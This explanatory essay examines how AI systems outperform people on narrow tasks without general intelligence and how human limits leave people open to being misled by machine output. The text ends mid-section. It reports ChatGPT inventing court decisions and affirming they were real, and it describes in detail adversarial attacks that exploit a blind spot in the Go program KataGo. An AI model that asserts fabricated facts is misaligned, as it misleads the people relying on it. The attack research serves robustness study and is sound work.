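# Superhuman Performance Without General Intelligence, and How Human Limits Let Machines Mislead Us

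## What counts as surpassing people, and what counts as being deceived?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems beat people at many tasks, and people read and act on a great deal of what these systems produce. One claim is that a system can outperform people without having general intelligence, the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including new ones. Another is that people are easy to mislead with machine output because their attention, memory and judgement are limited. The claims are linked because a machine may need only a few strengths to mislead someone, and someone who has seen those strengths may credit the machine with others it lacks.

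Chess programs are the usual example of high ability in a single domain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only played chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

The lawsuit Mata v. Avianca is an example of people being misled by a machine. In 2023 a passenger's lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited decisions no court had made. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. ChatGPT was far from able to run a lawsuit in 2023, but it could produce text that looked enough like case law to mislead a lawyer.

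### Which task, which people, under what conditions

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues of Google DeepMind, 2026) notes that "superhuman" means little unless we specify the task and which humans we are comparing against. The conditions of the comparison matter too. In the strict sense, superhuman performance means better results on a stated task than the best people achieve, but the term is often used for something weaker.

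The task matters because people treat test scores as signs of broader ability. Language models, systems that learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer, reason and act, can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, such a score may go along with other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we can't assume the same of a machine, so its score shows little more than that it is good at IQ puzzles.

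As for the people, Atari video games show how far the choice of opponent can move a verdict. Researchers who train AI systems on these games usually report a normalised score, which puts random play at 0% and a human reference player at 100%:

normalised score = 100% × (system's score − random score) / (reference player's score − random score)

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that the reference player was roughly a beginner. Rainbow, a learning algorithm of the time, had a median score of 200% across the games, which means it surpassed a novice. The human world records have a median of about 4,400% on the same scale.

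Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, also differ in which people they compare AI with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". Genewein and colleagues use the median person, and reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools.

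*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the share of them that a system outperforms. This accounts for variation among people, but the result still depends on who is sampled. A system at the 99th percentile of high-school graduates may still lose to every specialist.

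Even a single group of experts can yield two baselines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that experts with doctoral-level training scored 65% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions from late 2023, or 74% after discounting errors they identified themselves. The best model at the time scored 39%, and within about a year newer models had passed both expert scores.

The conditions of a comparison can reverse the ranking. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared finance professionals with two AI agents from spring 2026 on ten financial models, the large linked spreadsheets that banks use to value a company or plan a buyout. Expert graders gave the professionals 77.2% on average, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70.9% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 61.8%. But the professionals took 18.3 hours per financial model, while the agents took less than one.

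The professionals did better work, but the agents were much faster. The speed figure overstates the agents' advantage because it leaves out the time needed to check their work, and grading took over 2.5 hours per model. Even with that added to GPT-5.4's 58 minutes, a sound draft takes about three and a half hours instead of eighteen. A draft too flawed to repair saves no time, though, and the graders would have rebuilt two of GPT-5.4's ten models from scratch, six of Opus 4.6's and one of the professionals'. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* makes a similar criticism of the popular claim, based on a benchmark of professional tasks called GDPval, that AI models do such work a hundred times faster and cheaper. That claim includes only the time and cost of running the AI model.

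Time limits can also change the result. In *PaperBench* (2025), a test of replicating published AI research, OpenAI's o1 model led in the early hours, but people overtook it after 24 hours. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal standard, but experts had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took two to three days. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the next year's system worked from the ordinary wording within the contestants' 4.5 hours. It scored 35, a gold-medal standard, and only this second score can be compared directly with the contestants' scores.

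The condition on tools is difficult to set. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same tools. Genewein and colleagues point out that better technology also makes people more capable, which raises the human standard. In the extreme case, humanity could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and asking it, so Genewein and colleagues limit the experts in their definition to the technology available in 2010.

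*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found many faults in the language tests of the time and argued that the evidence therefore supported neither "models are better" nor "people are better". Some of those faults do not apply to the olympiad result, because the system was tested on new problems.

### Performance against breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can perform. Its grid has six rows for performance and two columns for breadth. A narrow system handles one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

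| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
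| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none yet |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with fluent, literate adults. This is a stricter standard than Burnell and colleagues' general sample.

A calculator is at Level 0 in the narrow column, even though it beats everyone at arithmetic. Level 0 is for systems that are not AI, however well they perform. Stockfish, a modern chess engine, is at Level 5 in the same column.

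ChatGPT is at Level 1 in the general column, because a general system is rated by the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the language models of 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. Their judgement about mathematics is now out of date, though the overall rating may be less so. In June 2026 Genewein and colleagues, two of whom had helped to draw up the grid, described current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" for AGI, by which they mean Level 2 in the general column.

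A system can be superhuman without general intelligence in two ways. A chess engine has one superhuman ability and no others. A language model can have many abilities, some above the best people and some below ordinary ones, a mix that the literature calls "jagged". Whether enough unevenly spread abilities add up to general intelligence depends on how the term is defined, and definitions differ. The grid does not settle the question, because Morris and colleagues call their placings approximate, offer no test, and hesitate to say what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general, though they expect it to be very high.

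### Deception by effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes a dictionary definition of "deceive" as "to cause to believe what is false". Many philosophers find this too broad because it includes deceiving by accident. For example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Under the dictionary definition, Steffi has deceived him. These philosophers use "deceive" only for causing a false belief intentionally, and "mislead" for causing one whether intentionally or not.

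The broad sense is more practical for machines, since an observer can check what a person believes far more easily than what a model intends. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, defend it by focusing on the deceived instead of the deceiver. One of their disputed cases is Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people in therapy. A patient who believes that Paro is alive has a false belief, whether or not anyone intended to create it. Critics deny that Paro deceives, because it can give comfort without anyone setting out to make patients believe this.

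Deception by effect occurs when a machine's output causes a person to form a false belief, or to keep one they would otherwise have dropped, whether or not anyone intended it. The second case matters for chatbots that agree with whatever the user says. Because the definition covers both fraud and accidental malfunction, calling something deception by effect doesn't imply that anyone is to blame.

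The invented court decisions deceived Schwartz if deception is judged by its effect, but other writers define it more narrowly. *AI Deception* (2023) requires a system to cause false beliefs systematically, in a way that promotes some outcome other than truth. A single invented citation would not meet that definition, but a steady habit of giving pleasing answers might. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) excludes errors and hallucinations (fluent inventions like these decisions), and counts only output that the system does not itself operate on as true. Whether a model intends to deceive is a separate question that depends on whether models have beliefs and goals at all, which is controversial. Someone can establish that a reader believes in a non-existent court case without settling that question.

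Persuading people with true statements is not deception if it leaves them with no false beliefs. A chatbot that uses accurate figures to talk a smoker into quitting, for example, has not deceived the smoker. But true statements can deceive when they imply something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an academic who books a hotel room as "Dr." so that the staff will think he is a physician. An experiment that measures only how far people changed their minds therefore measures persuasion, and someone still has to check the claims to find out whether people were left with false beliefs.

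### Four things to be wrong about

A person can be wrong about who produced something, as when a shopper takes a generated review for a customer's. They can also be wrong about how able the producer is. Crediting a machine with more understanding or ability than it has is called overattribution, and the classic example is users of ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s. A person can also be wrong about whether a particular statement is true. People also misjudge their own judgement. Someone who feels 90% sure of spotting fakes but is right half the time is poorly calibrated, meaning their stated confidence doesn't match the share of their answers that are right.

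A person can make one of these errors without making the others. Schwartz knew he was dealing with a machine, but he overrated what it could do and believed false statements. Another reader might take a machine's text for a human's and learn only true things from it. Mistaking a machine for a person is also poor evidence of the machine's ability. Morris and colleagues reject the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a person by conversation, as a measure of AGI, and say that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

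Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* instead divides deception by robots into three kinds: false signals about the outside world, signals of an ability or inner state that the robot lacks, and concealment of one that it has. The first corresponds to errors about truth and the second to overattribution. The third adds another possible error, underrating a machine. Danaher has no separate category for errors about authorship or about one's own judgement, perhaps because people rarely mistake a robot in the room for a person.

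### The human side

Chilson and Schwitzgebel list well-known weaknesses of human thinking compared with machines: a very limited working memory, slow reading and arithmetic, and an inability to do two demanding things at once. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can process several books in seconds. Four human limits are especially relevant to deception.

People can hold only a few items in working memory. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) put the span of immediate memory at about seven items, and later estimates are nearer four. So by the end of a long argument, a reader has forgotten the exact wording of its first premise.

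Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". For example, someone who gets a forty-page answer may check only the first page.

People take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily legible statements true slightly more often.

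People also tend to believe what they are told and to doubt it only afterwards, with effort. In experiments that Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published in 1990, participants read statements and learned whether each was true or false. When a second task interrupted them, they were more likely to remember false statements as true, but not to remember true ones as false. Later experiments found exceptions to this tendency.

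None of these limits requires a clever deceiver. Long, fluent, confident text will do, and language models produce it cheaply.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the two claims in a post of 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He expected artificial intelligence "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". In the grid's terms, he was predicting a Level 5 ability in a system with a lower general rating.

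Altman's remark about superhuman persuasion did not specify whom the machine would out-persuade, on what subject or in how long a conversation. In *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Lee (2023) collected reactions for Fox News. One commentator thought such an AI would only match a rhetorically gifted person, while another thought some AI was already superhuman. Both could be right, depending on the human used for comparison, which experimenters have since had to choose. Altman's remark also concerns persuasion, which may or may not involve deception. By October 2025, he was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

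## How have specialised systems beaten people at single tasks?

Chess engines, protein-structure predictors and hurricane models work in different ways, but each turns one kind of input into one kind of output that people can score. Engineers have made such systems better than people at their tasks by writing down expert knowledge and using it to guide a search, by having programs learn from games against themselves, and by training them on large historical records.

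### Deep Blue: search with a hand-written evaluation

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so Deep Blue looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards to choose a move, on the assumption that each side would always make its best move.

Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's best reply leads to a position scored +1 for White. After the second, one reply leads to +5 and another to −3. Black would choose the −3, so White should play the first move. Once the program has found the −3, it can skip all the other replies to the second move, because they cannot make that move any better for White. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of computation without changing which move the program chooses.

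A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 3 × 10¹⁸ ways to play the next twelve moves, six by each side. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. At that speed, it would have needed about 850 years to search them all. With ideal pruning, it would have needed to search only about four billion positions, which would take half a minute. In three minutes, Deep Blue looked about twelve moves ahead on average, and further along forcing sequences such as a series of checks.

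The machine's 480 chess chips scored each position using over 8,000 built-in features, including the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and whether any piece was trapped. According to slides from the chip-design conference Hot Chips, the designers wanted to include every evaluation term from chess books and to leave the machine with very few weaknesses, all of them hard for an opponent to exploit.

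An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. Campbell and colleagues decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch improving how it evaluated positions. They added features to correct mistakes it had made against Kasparov and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, and they more than doubled the number of chips. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, a narrow margin over only six games. If one of its two wins had been a loss, Kasparov would have won by the same score. Much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge was human knowledge, and its advantage was applying this knowledge to more than a hundred million positions a second.

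### AlphaGo and AlphaZero: evaluation learned from play

Nobody managed to write a good method for evaluating positions in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes this to the game's subtlety, which meant that programs had to learn to judge positions instead. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), learned first from records of human games. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and in 2017 AlphaZero extended this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

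*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero works. A neural network takes in the position and computes a probability for each move, **p**, which serves as a first guess at what to play, and a value, v, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The program then searches by playing out many imagined continuations. At each step it favours moves with a high probability, moves that have led to high values so far, and moves it has rarely tried. How often it tried each move determines a second set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than the first guess because it accounts for what happens several moves later.

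In training, AlphaZero plays both sides of a game to the end and records the result, z, as −1, 0 or +1. It then adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network valued a position at 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, whereas after a win it is 0.16. The second term is smallest when **p** matches **π**, so it pulls the network's first guess towards the outcome of the search. The third keeps the network's internal numbers small, a standard precaution against fitting noise in the data. As the network improves, the next search improves too, which gives the network a better target to learn from.

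AlphaZero started from random play and was given only the rules of chess. With 5,000 specialised chips generating games, it overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so what it learned in training made up for a much smaller search.

### How large is a lead?

Players and programmers usually express strength as an Elo rating, which turns a difference in rating into a prediction of results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, then

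expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. The formula also works backwards, from a score to a lead. Silver and colleagues report three matches of 100 games each, from which one can work out the leads in the last column.

| Game | AlphaZero's opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Implied lead |
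|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 0.64 | 100 points |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 0.91 | 400 points |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | 70 points |

AlphaZero lost no games in its first match against Stockfish, but the result implies a lead of only 100 Elo points, because strong chess players draw so often. Critics objected that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish. The version of the paper that *Science* published in 2018 reported 1,000 games played under championship conditions. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, which implies a lead of about 50 points.

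All these opponents were programs. The case for calling AlphaZero superhuman at chess is that engines had long beaten the best people and AlphaZero beat the engines. Subtracting a human rating from an engine's doesn't reliably measure the gap, because the two lists are not directly comparable. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, and the top engines are rated around 3,600 on lists of their own. If they shared a list, the difference of roughly 700 points would predict a score of about 0.98 per game for the engine. But ratings only describe differences among players who meet each other, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. The engine would almost certainly beat Carlsen easily, but only games between people and engines under fixed conditions could show how many points stronger it is.

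The formula also represents strength as a single quantity, so a player who beats a strong opponent should beat a weak one even more easily. This assumption failed badly in Go.

### AlphaFold and the hurricane model: prediction learned from records

AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its folded shape largely determines what it does in the body. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

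Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The system takes a protein's amino acid sequence and looks up similar sequences from other organisms. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network uses such clues to compute the position of each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. It learned from the many protein structures that laboratories had already worked out.

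In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP, a contest in which research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. The other entrants were scientists using their own software, so AlphaFold beat the best experts even though they had their best tools. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives and for those whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins.

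Hurricane forecasting is a more recent case. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al.), published in *Nature* in August 2026, describes Google DeepMind's model WeatherNext Cyclones. The model takes in the two most recent states of the world's atmosphere, including temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels, on a grid with squares about 28 kilometres across. It computes the state six hours later, along with each storm's position, strongest winds, central pressure and size. It then repeats the step from its own prediction until it reaches 15 days ahead. Random numbers vary each run, and up to 1,000 runs give a range of possible storms.

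Conventional models calculate the weather from the equations of physics. Meszaros (2026) explains in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the DeepMind model instead relies on patterns in past weather. It learned from decades of global data and from records of nearly 5,000 storms. The score for a storm's track is the distance between its predicted and actual position, and the score for its strength is the error in wind speed. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would normally take about a decade. Scientists do not fully understand how the model does so well on such a coarse grid.

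It has also beaten professional forecasters, at least at predicting a storm's track. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compared it with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center up to 6 September 2026. Its track forecasts were as much as 30% better at five days, while its strength forecasts were about as good as the center's. The center's forecasters already consult this model alongside others, so they could have made their track forecasts more accurate by copying its own.

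DeepMind's model has been better at predicting where storms go than how strong they get. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first projected a path towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model projected from the start that the storm would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. But Meszaros reports that the model predicted the storm's strength less well than the center's blend of models did. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found a similar split in storms from 2025. For about 90% of 41 storms, FGN, the network design used in DeepMind's model, gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than a leading physics-based system did. Yet it tended to forecast winds that were too weak.

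### Skill in one game stays there

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. The training method is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play shogi. Shogi players may put captured pieces back on the board, and the chess network has no output for such a move. Deep Blue was even more rigid, because its chips contained what Campbell and colleagues call a silicon chessboard, eight squares by eight.

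A person who moves from chess to shogi starts as a beginner, but can read the rules and is already used to looking for the opponent's threats. A network trained on chess is no use in shogi, so a new one has to be trained. Starting from scratch hardly matters for a company with enough chips, since a fresh AlphaZero needed less than two hours of training to overtake the champion shogi program, but it matters much more for tasks that a program cannot practise millions of times in a few hours.

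### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Even within its one game, a superhuman program can have weaknesses that ordinary play doesn't reveal. AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol hinted at this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts that Lee played an unexpected 78th move in the fourth game, after which AlphaGo made a mistake and lost.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched systematically for such weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available program that learns much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any professional. They trained an attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could use the copy to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers and had to obey the rules of Go.

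The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained a second attacker, which found a deeper flaw. The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network misjudges the danger, so KataGo doesn't save the ring in time and the attacker captures all of it. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture, so anyone using that estimate to follow the game would be badly misled.

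KataGo loses to the attacker less often when it searches more. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of continuations a program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best people, yet the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

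By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% puts the attacker more than 600 points above KataGo. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily, so no single scale of strength can rank all three.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo, without computer help during play. He also beat a KataGo program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage large enough that a human professional could expect to beat any opponent with it. Wang and colleagues call Pelrine a Go expert, while Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur ranking. He was a strong player but far too weak to beat KataGo by playing normally. Others have since used the same attack against several more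 leading Go programs.

Professionals had been training with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. KataGo's own training probably missed it because the program learned by playing against itself. Two copies of a program have the same blind spot, so neither exploits the other's, and training never corrects it.

### Attempts at repair

Go should be a good place to fix a flaw like this, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and the ring attack is simple enough to explain to a novice. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already set a small share of its training games to start from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker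 looked for new weaknesses and the defender then trained against it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's type of network.

Each defence nearly eliminated losses to the original attacker. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program, which searched with 65,536 visits per move.

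| Defence | Games won by the original attacker | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in KataGo's training (May 2024 version) | none | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent at most | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5%, at only 512 visits | 78% |

All three new attackers still used rings, with changes that people hardly notice. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

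Training against attacks did help. The attacker that won 42% of its games needed about a quarter as much computing power as the program it was attacking, and another that needed less did well at 512 visits but won only 4% at 4,096. Training against a far larger variety of attacks may close the gap. The vision transformer's losses make it unlikely that KataGo's type of network caused the flaw, which leaves self-play as a leading possible cause.

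### People have blind spots too

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after being measured. Experts also have lapses in their own field. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. So KataGo's blind spot does not show that it lacks something every human expert has.

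Still, KataGo's attacker can make it blunder in nearly every game, and Kramnik's opponent could not have done that to him. A person who knows about the illusion can also avoid being misled by using a ruler. In Go, people easily learn to defend against every form of the ring attack, whereas KataGo learned to stop one version and then lost to others that look much the same.

This comparison is not entirely fair, because Wang and colleagues' attacker practised against an opponent that never changed, and nobody can test strategies for months on a professional player who stays the same. Such a test might reveal human weaknesses as strange as KataGo's. But a person who loses to a trick can work out what went wrong before the next game, whereas KataGo keeps losing to the same trick until someone retrains it.

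### Tasks with a score

AlphaZero's chess network can only play chess, and it plays better than any human. This proves that a system does not need broad abilities to achieve superhuman results on a well-defined task. AlphaFold and the hurricane model show that the same is true outside games, where the output is useful and the rules are not all known in advance.

However, people did much of the broader thinking by picking the task, deciding what information the system received and choosing how to score it. The rules of chess and Go provide a score after every game, so a program can practise as often as its owners can afford. For proteins and storms, the systems learned from answers that scientists had spent decades collecting. Mathematics also has a clear score when software can check a proof, which has helped language models get better at it.

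These systems don't show that every task can have such a score. Even in hurricane forecasting, accuracy is only part of what makes a forecast useful. Lowry explains that the National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because people find it hard to act on a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell neared Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the center's forecasts, but its early forecasts jumped around far more.

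Engineers could add a penalty for such jumps to the model's score. They would first need someone to decide how many kilometres of accuracy to give up for a steadier forecast, and the answer may differ between a ship's captain and a hospital. An official deciding whether to evacuate a city faces a harder trade-off between the harm of an unnecessary evacuation and the danger of a late one. Records of past storms can help to estimate how likely each outcome is, but they can't determine how much weight each should get.

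## What do today's language models do better than people, and what worse?

Language models are furthest ahead of people in mathematics, where software can check a proof. The same models do much worse at paid freelance projects, and early in 2026 one of the best still misread about half the clock faces in a test.

### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as one counts higher. A standard formula, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to a number x. If π(x) is the true count, the hypothesis amounts to saying that for some constant C the error always stays within

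|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C · √x · log x

With C = 1/(8π), this holds for all x ≥ 2,657. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula's error there is at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checking programs accepted the proof within a day, and two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

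MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he started in a simpler area of mathematics and steered the work towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together, but not what either could have done alone.

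Nobody has yet produced a version of the proof that people can read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians also want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, which this one doesn't yet do.

Many other open problems have been resolved in the same period. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four. Some of the recent solutions came from AI alone, and others from people with heavy AI assistance.

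Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI's strength is not mainly in finding counterexamples, even though a computer can try a great many cases and one failure is enough to disprove a general statement.

OpenAI's mass release of mathematical results gives some idea of how often a model fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published 372 results on 6 October. OpenAI described 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly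 estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

The model fully solved only about 6% of the problems posed. But no person had solved any of the problems before, and no mathematician could seriously attempt 4,000 of them across most areas of mathematics.

Models also do well on problems whose answers are already known. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, or standard test, from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved.

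The open problems are better evidence of ability than the benchmark. A model's training data may have included a benchmark question, or one much like it, but the model can't have memorised the solution to a problem nobody had solved.

A model that leads in mathematics may trail in other areas. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into indexes of ability, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics index. On the software index it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

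### Paid work on a computer

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects include animations, product designs, architectural plans and small video games. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

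In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems but fails to match a freelancer on about four projects in five. The two percentages can't be compared directly. Still, very few people could solve even one of the mathematics problems, while at least one working professional had been able to complete each freelance project.

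Long projects may be harder partly because small errors add up. Suppose a project has 20 parts, a client will reject it if any part is bad, and an agent gets each part right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the project succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Freelancers make mistakes too, but they can look over the finished video or floor plan and fix what is wrong before sending it. Raising the agent's reliability on each part to 98% would nearly double the share of acceptable projects, to 67%, which may be why scores can rise so fast.

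The index leaves out jobs that depend on talking with the client or working in a team, and its evaluators judge only the finished product, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI could take over 41.3% of freelance work.

OpenAI's test results for operating a computer fall between those for mathematics and those for freelance work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

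### Puzzle games

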